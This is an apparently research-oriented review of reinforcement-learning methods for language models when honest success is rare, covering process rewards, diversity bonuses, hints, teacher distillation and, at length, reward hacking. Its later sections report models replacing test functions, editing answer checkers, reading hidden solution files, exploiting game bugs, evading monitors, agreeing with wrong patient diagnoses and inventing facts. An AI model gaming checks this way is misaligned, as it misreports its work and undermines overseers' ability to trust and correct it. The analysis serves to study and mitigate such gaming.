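The learner trained on the product scored well with the model used to reward it in training but poorly with an outside model. VeriGate's learner scored lower with the training model but over four times as high with the outside one. Neither learner solved more than about 2 per cent of the problems, so VeriGate's better-looking reasoning had not yet led to correct answers there.

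The gamed answers had more words and steps than other wrong answers, and certain stylistic words kept appearing in them. The process reward model was giving near-perfect scores to tidy, well-structured steps in wrong solutions. This can't be the padding exploit from the table, because the learner was maximising the product of the step scores, which falls with every step that scores below 1. For a 20-step answer to reach 0.5, its steps must average about 0.97. Replacing the sum with a product or a minimum would not have prevented this, because the scores themselves were wrong.

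Gaming the training problems did not stop the model from solving others. After training on the hard problems from MATH, the product-trained model averaged 23.4 per cent on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9 for GRPO and 24.7 for VeriGate. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it is unclear whether the product reward taught the model something useful or only did less damage than GRPO. The same reward produced an average of only 10.0 per cent when training used the full set of problems, where it replaced a verifier that gave a useful signal.

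### How far VeriGate's own credit resists gaming

Agrawal and colleagues offer a proof that VeriGate's credit is harder to exploit. If a stylistic trick adds the same amount to the credit of every step in a group, or multiplies it by the same factor, the rescaling cancels the effect. The proof is correct, but it covers only tricks that every sampled answer already uses. When a trick is new, only some answers in the group use it, and those answers get higher advantages. Training therefore rewards the trick until every answer uses it, and by then the learner has adopted it.

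The proof doesn't cover length either, so the padding exploit can return inside the gate. Suppose an all-fail group contains one answer with five steps scored 0.9 each and another with 19 steps scored 0.8 each and a last step scored 0.1. Because VeriGate adds up the scores from each step onward, the first step gets credit of 15.3 in the long answer and 4.5 in the short one. The average credit over all 25 steps is 6.7. The long answer's first step therefore has an advantage of about 1.9, while every step of the short answer has a negative advantage.

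Credit also falls towards the end of every answer, because fewer steps remain, so the method discourages the late steps of long answers. The overall effect on length isn't obvious from the formula. Dividing each step's credit by the number of steps left would remove the direct reward for length, but the designer would have to test whether crediting a step for what follows it still helped.

### Paying for variety

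A diversity bonus doesn't require anyone to judge which failed answer is better. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce DIVER, which compares the eight answers in a group. One version measures how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the others, and another measures the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer.

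Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping, with the diversity of the text so far as the potential, and claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The shaping theorem guarantees this only if the potential ends at zero. In their derivation, the bonuses add up to the diversity of the finished answer, so the potential doesn't end at zero and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The protection comes instead from three practical rules. DIVER caps the bonus, shrinks it as training goes on, and gives it only to correct answers. Hu and colleagues adopted these rules because diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems. When they tested the last rule by giving the bonus to wrong answers, or to all answers, responses became far longer and test accuracy fell badly. Longer text presumably has more room to differ from other text. A length penalty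 stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor, so the model was not just padding. It was being rewarded for varied answers, and far more of the possible variations are wrong than right.

Rewarding only correct answers avoided both problems. With the two measures combined, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for GRPO with a higher upper limit on token changes and 41.8 for the best competing exploration method. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, DIVER averaged 58.8 per cent and the same GRPO system 55.2.

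The cap limits how much accuracy the learner can give up for the bonus and still gain reward. If a correct answer earns at most 1.1, a learner that collects the full bonus every time must have a pass rate above 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, to earn more than a perfectly accurate learner without the bonus. GRPO weakens the cap in groups where every answer is correct, because it magnifies differences in reward and the bonus is then the only difference. This is safer than in other groups, since the bonus can only favour one correct answer over another. The learner could still earn the bonus by adding unusual formulas to a correct solution.

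### What each safeguard gives up

VeriGate and DIVER both use the verifier to decide when to give extra reward. VeriGate gives it when no answer is correct, while DIVER gives it only to correct answers.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the learner gets when nothing is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores only in all-fail groups (VeriGate) | Step scores overruling the verifier | The full step signal, including its errors |
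| Bonus only for correct answers (DIVER) | Wrong answers earning anything | Nothing |
| Cap on the bonus | Partial credit outbidding a correct answer | The bonus, at full strength under GRPO |
| Minimum of the step scores | Padding, and good steps hiding a bad one | A signal from the weakest step only |

Rewarding only correct answers is the safest rule for a group where every answer fails, but also the least useful, because all the answers still get the same reward. It can help only indirectly, by making such groups less common later. During training, DIVER left fewer prompts without a correct answer than the methods it was compared with.

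A cap does little in an all-fail group unless the designer also stops GRPO from rescaling the bonus, for example by dividing by a fixed number. A cap can also remove useful differences, because all answers that reach it earn the same bonus. The minimum can work inside VeriGate's gate, where it would remove the reward for length, but it would still pass on the process reward model's mistakes about individual steps.

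Those mistakes matter more than describing VeriGate as a fallback suggests. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct answer on 45.6 per cent of MATH prompts and 82.9 per cent of the harder problems from the *DAPO* dataset. One pass of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 39.9 and 78.2 per cent. VeriGate would therefore use the process reward model's scores on most of the harder problems, where they are less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on the *DAPO* ones, where many correct solutions got low marks.

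## Can the task be made easier instead?

A designer can keep the original verifier and change the task so that some of the learner's answers are actually correct, which removes the need for a process reward model.

### Mixing in easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh tried this on a search puzzle. The learner, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. It never solved the hard version, in which the centre has ten branches and each path is ten nodes long.

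They first tried four training methods on the hard graphs alone:

- Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO samples continuations before and after each step of an answer, and credits the step with the change in their success rate.
- Progress Rewards works similarly, but a second model, the prover, writes the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aims for at least one success in N attempts, which should encourage varied answers.

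All four methods stayed at zero, but they all succeeded on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model could already solve about 20 per cent of the time. VinePPO's failure follows from its formula, because if no continuation succeeds, the success rate is zero before and after every step.

The failure of Progress Rewards is more surprising. Prakash and Buvanesh tested it with provers that could solve about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs, so at least half the steps received some credit. The learner still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too unlike the learner. A step that helps a prover finish is presumably little use to a learner that can't continue from it.

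They then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training problems, mixing the different sizes of graph in equal parts:

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Average training reward | Learns the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | – | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | about 0.5 | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | about 0.5 | No |
| All three | about 1 | Yes |

The weaker prover's performance helps explain the second row. It had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs. A learner that masters the medium graphs can therefore start solving hard ones, and ordinary training can build on those successes.

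The learner picked up habits from the other two easy sets that didn't carry over to the hard problems. With two-branch graphs in the mixture, it often explored only two branches before answering. With two-node paths, it looked up the answer in the list of connections. A reward of 0.5 meant it was solving the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. The verifier graded every answer correctly, but a designer who watched only the average reward could mistake this for progress on the real task. Measuring reward on the hard problems separately would reveal the failure.

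Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to tell in advance which will help. Their evidence comes from one small model and one artificial puzzle, and the method still needs some problems the learner can already solve.

### Hints

A designer without a set of problems graded by difficulty can make a hard problem easier by adding a hint to the prompt. SAGE, the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), does this only when every answer in a group gets the same reward. The verifier and the reward stay the same, and the model gets no hints at test time. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.3, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15 to 94 per cent.

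The learner is then training on a different prompt from the one it will eventually face. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a correct answer y depends on the hint h:

ρ(y) = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

Hint reliance is how much the learner's answer depends on the hint. It is near zero if the learner would have been about as likely to write the answer without the hint. For example, a learner told to try factoring still has to find the factors, so it would rely on the hint less than a learner given the factors.

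Let p_h be the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. Averaged over the correct hinted answers, the reliance equals log(p_h/p) plus a KL divergence between the correct answers with and without the hint. A KL divergence is never negative, so

p ≥ p_h · exp(−average reliance)

Xia and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that success with the hint transfers to the original problem. However, both pass rates describe the same learner before it trains on the hinted answers, so the inequality doesn't prove that training on them will raise p. The inequality also implies that a powerful hint on a very hard problem can't have low reliance. If the hint raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.5, the average reliance is at least log 50, or about 3.9.

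Their method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints after seeing the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. A hint earns more if it produces a mixture of right and wrong answers, and less if the right ones rely on it heavily. None of the tests below included hints. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
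| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The models therefore keep some of the skill when the hints are removed. The penalty itself added only 0.9 and 1.5 points, and Xia and colleagues reported each model's best checkpoint. Each training step also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long with HiLL as with GRPO.

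One of HiLL's sample hints shows how this kind of help can go wrong. The problem gives a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and asks for the shorter diagonal. The hint mentions a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10 and "a result just above 25", when the answer is exactly 25. HiLL is supposed to reject hints that leak the final answer, but it let this one through, and a learner could use the number without doing the geometry.

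The reliance penalty for such copying would be very small, because in practice HiLL divides the total reliance by the length of the answer. If the hint raises the probability of the right final number from 0.01 to 0.5 and changes nothing else in a 500-token answer, the total reliance is 3.9, but the average per token is only 0.008. At HiLL's settings, the penalty then lowers the hint's reward by less than 3 per cent.

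### Withdrawing the help

Christiano has argued that when success is rare, designers should keep the reward unchanged and treat partial credit, shaping and demonstrations as hints to the learning algorithm. Training would rely on the hints at first and then shift towards the actual reward.

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this shift in emphasis. Early in training, the gradients from hinted and unhinted answers were often nearly at right angles, so a step that improved hinted answers did little for unhinted ones. Unhinted accuracy rose faster at first with several hints per problem but later declined, whereas with one hint it rose more slowly and kept rising.

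Their method, HATCH, has the learner write its own hints from reference solutions. It multiplies the advantages of hinted answers by a weight β that shrinks as the learner begins to succeed unaided:

β = κuᵞ, capped at 1

Here u is the number of all-fail groups divided by the total number of all-fail and mixed groups, smoothed over recent steps. The constant κ sets the overall strength of β, and γ sets how sharply β falls as u decreases. With κ at 1 and γ at 5, the value that worked best, β is 0.59 when u is 0.9 and 0.03 when u is 0.5.

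They compared ways of setting the weight on an 8-billion-parameter model, again testing without hints:

| Weight on hinted answers | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No hinted answers (GRPO) | 47.58 |
| Constant | 44.96 |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.25 |
| Falling exponentially in stages | 51.25 |
| Tied to the share of all-fail groups (HATCH) | 53.76 |

With a constant weight, the learner did worse than one trained without hints. It seems to have come to rely on hints, which are missing at test time. However, the hinted versions also trained the learner to write hints, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't fully isolate the effect of seeing them. HATCH's lead over GRPO was smaller for smaller models, at 3.56 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.70 points with 1 billion.

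*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) found that high-level suggestions consistently worked better as hints than partial answers did, including on types of problem outside the training data.

### Answers from a teacher

If the learner fails even with hints, a stronger model can show it a correct answer. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, combine two kinds of help from a teacher. The first scores each token that the learner writes:

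A = log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

A token's score is positive if the teacher was more likely than the learner to write it at that point. In failed answers most scores are negative, which discourages what the learner wrote without showing it what to write instead. Han and colleagues therefore also train the learner directly on a correct answer from the teacher.

Their method, RSTG, uses both only when every answer in a group fails, and otherwise runs ordinary GRPO. It multiplies the token scores by the share of eight attempts in which the teacher solved the problem. It also ignores tokens unless the learner was uncertain or the two models disagreed strongly. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

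| Training | 1.7B learner, 4B teacher | 4B learner, 4B teacher | 3B learner, 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's token scores only | 47.67 | 61.78 | 25.17 |
| GRPO | 51.57 | 64.94 | 27.41 |
| GRPO and token scores | 51.37 | 63.37 | 27.77 |
| RSTG | 55.39 | 66.89 | 28.66 |

For the smallest learner, weighting by the teacher's success rate raised the score from 51.37 to 52.69, and selecting tokens raised it to 53.24. Adding the teacher's correct answers produced the largest gain, raising the score to 55.39. But when Han and colleagues kept those answers and removed the weighting and token selection, the score fell to 51.74.

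The results depend heavily on the teacher. Using token scores alone, Han and colleagues got the best results with about 2,000 problems that the learner had failed in all eight attempts and the teacher had solved in all eight. Training on the full set of 57,000 problems gave worse results. Weighting the teacher too heavily also hurt results, apparently because the learner settled near the teacher's level and stopped exploring. RSTG therefore starts with a small weight and reduces it during training.

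A learner can inherit its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher reaches the right number by a shortcut, its answer still passes the verifier and becomes a training example. RSTG keeps the shortest correct answer out of eight, which might favour such shortcuts. Han and colleagues don't report checking the reasoning.

Good answers can fail to help a learner if they are too unlike its own. LUFFY, an earlier method, replaces one of the learner's answers in each group with one from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues, LUFFY lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average score from 17.8 per cent before training to 14.7 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B reached 41.7 per cent with LUFFY, slightly higher than with GRPO. Xia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's way of writing was too different from Llama's for the smaller model to learn from.

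A model can also act as its own teacher. One copy, the teacher, is given the reference solution and scores the tokens that another copy, the learner, generates without it. *DemoPSD* (2026) warns of privileged information leakage, in which the learner can't fully match a teacher that has extra information, so after rapid early gains it may start to memorise links between problems and their solutions. However, on TauBench, which tests models on simulated customer-service tasks, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase in leakage as training went on.

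It is also unclear how much such learners gain from the solution itself. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) found that learners could improve without the correct solution, and that on several benchmarks the solution to a different problem worked better than the correct one. Some of the gain may come from reasoning habits the model already had.

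Help based on the learner's own work may be more useful than a finished solution. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a self-teacher was given either the reference solution or a critique matched to the learner's steps. Scores were 5.27 points higher with the critique. With the full solution, the teacher changed its predictions at every token, including those that were already right.

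### Meeting halfway

Christiano's proposal goes further and has the demonstrator adapt to the learner. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another note from his blog, describes it as a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, the learner Arthur and the discriminator Eva. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur.

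Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. The game continues until one of the three can make no more progress:

- Eva can't tell the other two apart. Since Hugh always succeeds, Arthur must be succeeding too, or Eva could use his failures to identify him.
- Hugh can't find a way to complete the task that looks like Arthur's work.
- Arthur can't find a way to behave that looks like Hugh's.

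Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the learner, can't do. Eva, who tries to tell them apart, learns that anyone who collects a star is human, so Arthur chases stars and scores badly, even if he could match Hugh's score in other ways. Under ordinary imitation, he keeps doing this. In Christiano's version, Hugh sees that the stars give Arthur away and stops collecting them, so Eva has to look for another difference. If the score is the only difference left, Arthur has to raise his score to pass for Hugh.

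The method can teach only tasks in what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, meaning tasks that each can do in a way Eva can't distinguish from the other's. The intersection can be much smaller than either one's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it includes no way of moving. More formally, the method fails if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, such that Arthur can't learn any in the first and Hugh can't learn any in the second. The method can still work for the clumsy block-stacker in Christiano's earlier example if Hugh can also stack slowly.

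Christiano expects less gaming because both AI systems optimise only for Eva's guesses, not for results in the world. Hugh does any planning about how to do the task well. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she can also treat it as a sign that Arthur acted rather than Hugh, who would be very unlikely to cause one, so Arthur has a reason to avoid catastrophes.

The argument still leaves Arthur, like a GAN's generator, with an incentive to exploit Eva's errors. Christiano assumes that Eva can distinguish success from failure, which excludes the worst of these errors but doesn't explain how to prevent them.

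Eva's job is also harder than an ordinary discriminator's. Christiano notes that experience with GANs shows that Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in ability. Eva must also learn from all of Arthur's past strategies, or the two could keep cycling through the same ones. Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know what gives him away. He could learn this from detailed feedback, from a model simple enough to inspect, or from explanations that Eva learns to write. In harder cases he might need AI assistance to imitate Arthur, for example by directing an AI-controlled character with instructions like "move to point X".

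Christiano argues for this but reports no experiment. He suggests that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy.

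## Do systems game the reward more when honest success is rare?

Making a task easier gives the system honest successes to learn from. It may also make gaming the reward less likely, because the reward for finding a loophole depends on how well the other answers to the same prompt scored.

### A lone cheat in a group of 16

Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to a prompt and one is a cheat, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects the other 15, the cheat gets an advantage of 3.87, as any lone accepted answer would. If eight of the others are honest successes, the verifier accepts nine answers in all, and the cheat's advantage is √(7/9), or about 0.88.

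| Honest successes beside the cheat | Cheat's advantage in GRPO | Cheat's share of the push towards accepted answers | Advantage if divided by the mean (MaxRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | all of it | 15 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1/2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 1/5 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1/9 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0 | – | 0 |

Honest successes weaken the push towards the cheat. They lower the advantage of every accepted answer, and they take a share of the total push, which GRPO divides equally among accepted answers. When the other 15 answers all fail, the cheat turns a group that would have given no training signal into one of the strongest signals in the batch.

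Methods that give hard prompts more weight, such as MaxRL, should enlarge this difference. Eight honest successes cut the cheat's advantage about fourfold in GRPO and about nineteenfold in MaxRL. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result.

### A coding task with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared easy and hard problems directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Nobody instructed or fine-tuned the model to use this loophole.

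Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO for 400 steps, using 16 answers per prompt. They repeated each experiment ten times with the problems in a different order. They counted a run as gamed if answers that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones, or if accuracy fell below half its starting level.

The experiment used three training sets of 992 problems. The model's starting success rate was 20 per cent on the hard set, 38 on the medium set and 49 on the easy set. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended with the model gaming the reward, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. On average, gaming took hold about 70 steps later on the easy set. Even among runs where the model gamed the reward, models trained on easier problems scored about 4 percentage points higher on a shared test set with the loophole closed.

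Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to 800 steps to check whether they had only needed more time to find the loophole. Neither gaming nor accuracy changed significantly.

Each set had only ten runs. All ten gamed the reward in one set and six did in the other, a difference that could still be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). The evidence for the delay is stronger (p < 0.001), and runs with monitors showed the same pattern.

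Wong and colleagues suggest that more correct answers reduce gaming, which agrees with the lone-cheat calculation. But the easy set could also include problems the model had solved in all 16 trial attempts, which the hard set excluded. When every other answer in a group is correct, a cheating answer earns no advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of adding honest successes to difficult groups from the benefit of adding problems on which cheating was pointless.

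### Does credit for each test help?

If gaming starts because the first few cheats get a large advantage, giving ordinary failures some reward might slow it. Wong and colleagues tried this by rewarding the share of tests passed. With this change, the first 50 cheats in a run got a lower average advantage, probably because partial credit had raised the average reward in their groups.

With partial credit, gaming took hold slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and gaming ended up about as common as without it. Partial credit made the cheat stand out less from other attempts, but the cheat still earned full marks. In two runs with credit per test, the model collapsed into producing extremely long, useless answers. One of these runs used a version of the task without the loophole, so the reward itself seems to have caused the collapse.

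### How rare success weakens a monitor

Another way to discourage gaming is to add a monitor, a second overseer that subtracts a penalty from the reward when it detects cheating. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, stronger penalties reduced gaming but raised the risk that the model would learn to evade the monitor.

Even a monitor that the model cannot evade may not be enough when honest success is rare. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random. With a penalty of 3 points, a cheat that passes and compiles earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. They put the expected reward for an honest attempt at about 1.25 when the model solves 35 per cent of problems, which is consistent with 0.5 for compiling, plus 3 × 0.35 for solving problems, minus 0.1 × 3 for false alarms.

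The same calculation gives the success rate at which the two options are equally good:

| Monitor's accuracy | Reward for cheating | Reward for honest attempts at success rate s | Cheating pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.8 | 0.2 + 3s | s is below 20 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 1.4 | 3s − 0.4 | s is below 60 per cent |

The hard set's starting success rate was 20 per cent. GRPO's training signal depends on the success rate on each prompt, so the hardest prompts can still favour cheating even when the average success rate is reasonably high.

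A second task in the same study has a similar incentive. The model answers a patient's medical question, to which the researchers have added a suggested diagnosis that is right half the time. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference earns 1, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so a model that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75. Before training, the model's success rate was 25 per cent on the standard questions and 56 per cent on an easier set, so always agreeing has a smaller advantage on the easier set. Using easier questions was one of three changes that each contributed to reducing agreement with wrong diagnoses, and together they brought it down to the level of a model trained without the flaw.

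In the third task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score for detail by inventing facts. Easier subjects made gaming slightly worse with one of the two kinds of monitor. The lone-cheat argument may apply less well here because the score is a sum of graded qualities. An honest biography that falls short still earns some reward, so one with invented facts is unlikely to be the only one in its group to earn any.

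### Which verifier errors does a learner exploit?

Wong and colleagues' loophole let a program replace its tests. Many verifiers can't be tampered with in this way but still accept some wrong answers by mistake. When honest success is rare, these mistakes make up more of what the learner is rewarded for. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones:

| Correct answers | Accepted answers | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
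|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5.95 per cent | 83 per cent |

The harm verifier errors do depends on whether the learner can reproduce them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. If errors are random, no kind of wrong answer is more likely to pass than another, so the learner has nothing to exploit. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped.

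Wong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Simulated monitors that were 70 or 90 per cent accurate and made random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

Verifier errors tied to a recognisable feature are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) that built such errors into the verifiers for arithmetic tasks. With a clean verifier, the learner reached 85.6 per cent accuracy. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The learner did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time.

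The damage tracked the product of how often the learner used the feature at the start and how much advantage it gained by using it. That advantage is larger when the learner does worse without the feature. If the feature gets an answer accepted half the time, a learner that is otherwise right 85 per cent of the time would be accepted less often by using it, while one that is right 5 per cent of the time would be accepted more often. As Gupta and Joshi report it, Egashira and colleagues' result covers only the learner that is usually right, so the claim about the learner that is rarely right is a prediction.

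Another study in the review provides more direct evidence. In it, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Their early attempts to cheat failed and they backed off, but they later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

Even reproducible errors don't always grow during training. The review also covers training on MBPP, a collection of short programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. These tests inflated the reward during training but left accuracy on held-out problems unchanged, and false acceptance didn't increase over 800 steps.

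### When cheats outnumber honest answers

Once a learner can cheat reliably, the balance between cheats and honest successes affects whether training makes its answers more or less correct. Moya and colleagues varied this balance in a small simulated task while keeping the starting acceptance rate at two-thirds. When cheats made up 10 per cent of accepted answers, correctness rose throughout training. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the start.

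Their equations suggest why cheating can reinforce itself. Cheats influence the direction of training in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so as that share grows, training pushes the learner more strongly towards cheating, unless whatever distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones pushes it away from cheats.

They found the same decline in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair, and each prompt contained a hint in which only the last pair was right. The model had first trained on demonstrations of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent, with the same pattern in all five runs.

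This model was already copying hints more often (39.1 per cent of answers) than it solved the task (30.5 per cent). The result therefore shows how quickly a model can come to rely on a cheat it already knows, but not how likely a struggling model is to discover one.

A modest amount of outside checking reversed the result. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and pushed the model away from the wrong ones, correctness reached 95.2 per cent.

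### Errors shared across prompts

A cheat's success also depends on how many problems it works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, their verifier accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. They kept the number of errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

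The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one affects the others. Let V be the pass rate and u the share of problems that accept a given wrong answer. If the advantage is the reward minus its mean, the wrong answer gets 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the learner is equally likely to give this answer to every problem, and training carries over equally between problems, the average push is

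u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The wrong answer becomes more common when the share of problems on which it is accepted exceeds the pass rate. A wrong answer accepted on 30 per cent of problems would become more common at a pass rate of 10 per cent and less common at 60 per cent. At a low pass rate, each acceptance strongly reinforces the wrong answer, while each rejection weakens it only slightly.

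Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly. Li and colleagues derive a more general version, in which u weights each problem by how likely the learner is to give the wrong answer and how strongly training carries over. They warn that this version still describes only part of the change and can't predict where training will end.

Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8 per cent of accepted ones, averaged over problems. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average share rose to 16.0 per cent, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent and the median was below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, gaming increased in all ten runs with the shared wrong answer. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

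Li and colleagues also trained with GRPO, using groups of eight. The proportion of accepted answers containing the shared error rose by 66 percentage points, while the proportion containing errors specific to one problem fell by 10. This might reflect the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes. However, the GRPO runs also estimated the gradient from samples, while the main experiment calculated it exactly, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that weighting.

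These results can help a designer decide which errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One targeted a wrong answer shared by all problems, and the other targeted scattered errors. Fixing the shared error led to higher accuracy than fixing the scattered ones, by 8 points at the standard learning rate and 38 points at a larger one. The verifier's reward was high after either repair, so a designer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

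The network in these experiments had only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues had planted the wrong answers during earlier training. They offer their account as a hypothesis for why larger studies disagree. Gaps in a test suite are usually specific to one problem, while a trick that overwrites the tests works on every problem.

### Finished models and harder games

All these experiments trained the model with rewards. A finished model can also cheat without further training, and task difficulty seems to affect this too.

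In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models text-based games and access to a set of files. One file contained the solution, and another showed the game's source code, which had an exploitable bug. A program recorded each time a model read the solution or used the bug, so the researchers didn't have to rely on another model's judgement.

The experiments covered three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten attempts for each combination of model, game and level. Wordle became harder with fewer guesses, Tower of Hanoi with more disks, and the 15-puzzle with more initial shuffles. For most models and games, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty.

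A harder Tower of Hanoi takes more moves, which gives a model more opportunities to look through the files. That can't explain the effect in Wordle, where the harder versions allow fewer guesses.

Since no training took place, the lone-cheat calculation can't be the cause either. The models must already have had some tendency to look for a workaround when a task is difficult. Earlier training may have produced it, but Roth and colleagues did not test where it came from.

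In a longer Wordle experiment, models kept their memory across ten consecutive games. Three models cheated, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

A model may cheat more as its own tasks get harder, but weaker models don't necessarily cheat more than stronger ones. In Roth and colleagues' full benchmark of 21 games, Gemma-4-31b won the smallest share of games without cheating, 39.6 per cent, but its average cheating rate was only 9.0 per cent. GLM-5.1 won 56.9 per cent without cheating and had a cheating rate of 25.9 per cent.

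### Why rare success isn't enough

A learner also has to find the loophole. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on Countdown, the number puzzle also used to test RARO. The models could edit both the file that stated the puzzle and the file that checked the answer, so cheating was always possible. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzles.

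Previous exposure to cheating made a large difference. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, of which about 1.2 per cent were cheats. During later reinforcement learning, cheating peaked at 80 to 90 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning. The scarcity of honest success does not easily explain these differences, since all the models faced the same kind of puzzle.

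Some models began cheating once their true accuracy had stopped improving, as the scarcity argument would predict, but others gave up correct solutions they were already producing. Even for a learner that often succeeds honestly, a loophole that works every time can earn more reward.

Difficulty did play a part in how the cheats got into the training data. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They then kept the cheats in the data because they kept every solution that passed the tests, which is a common way to filter such data.

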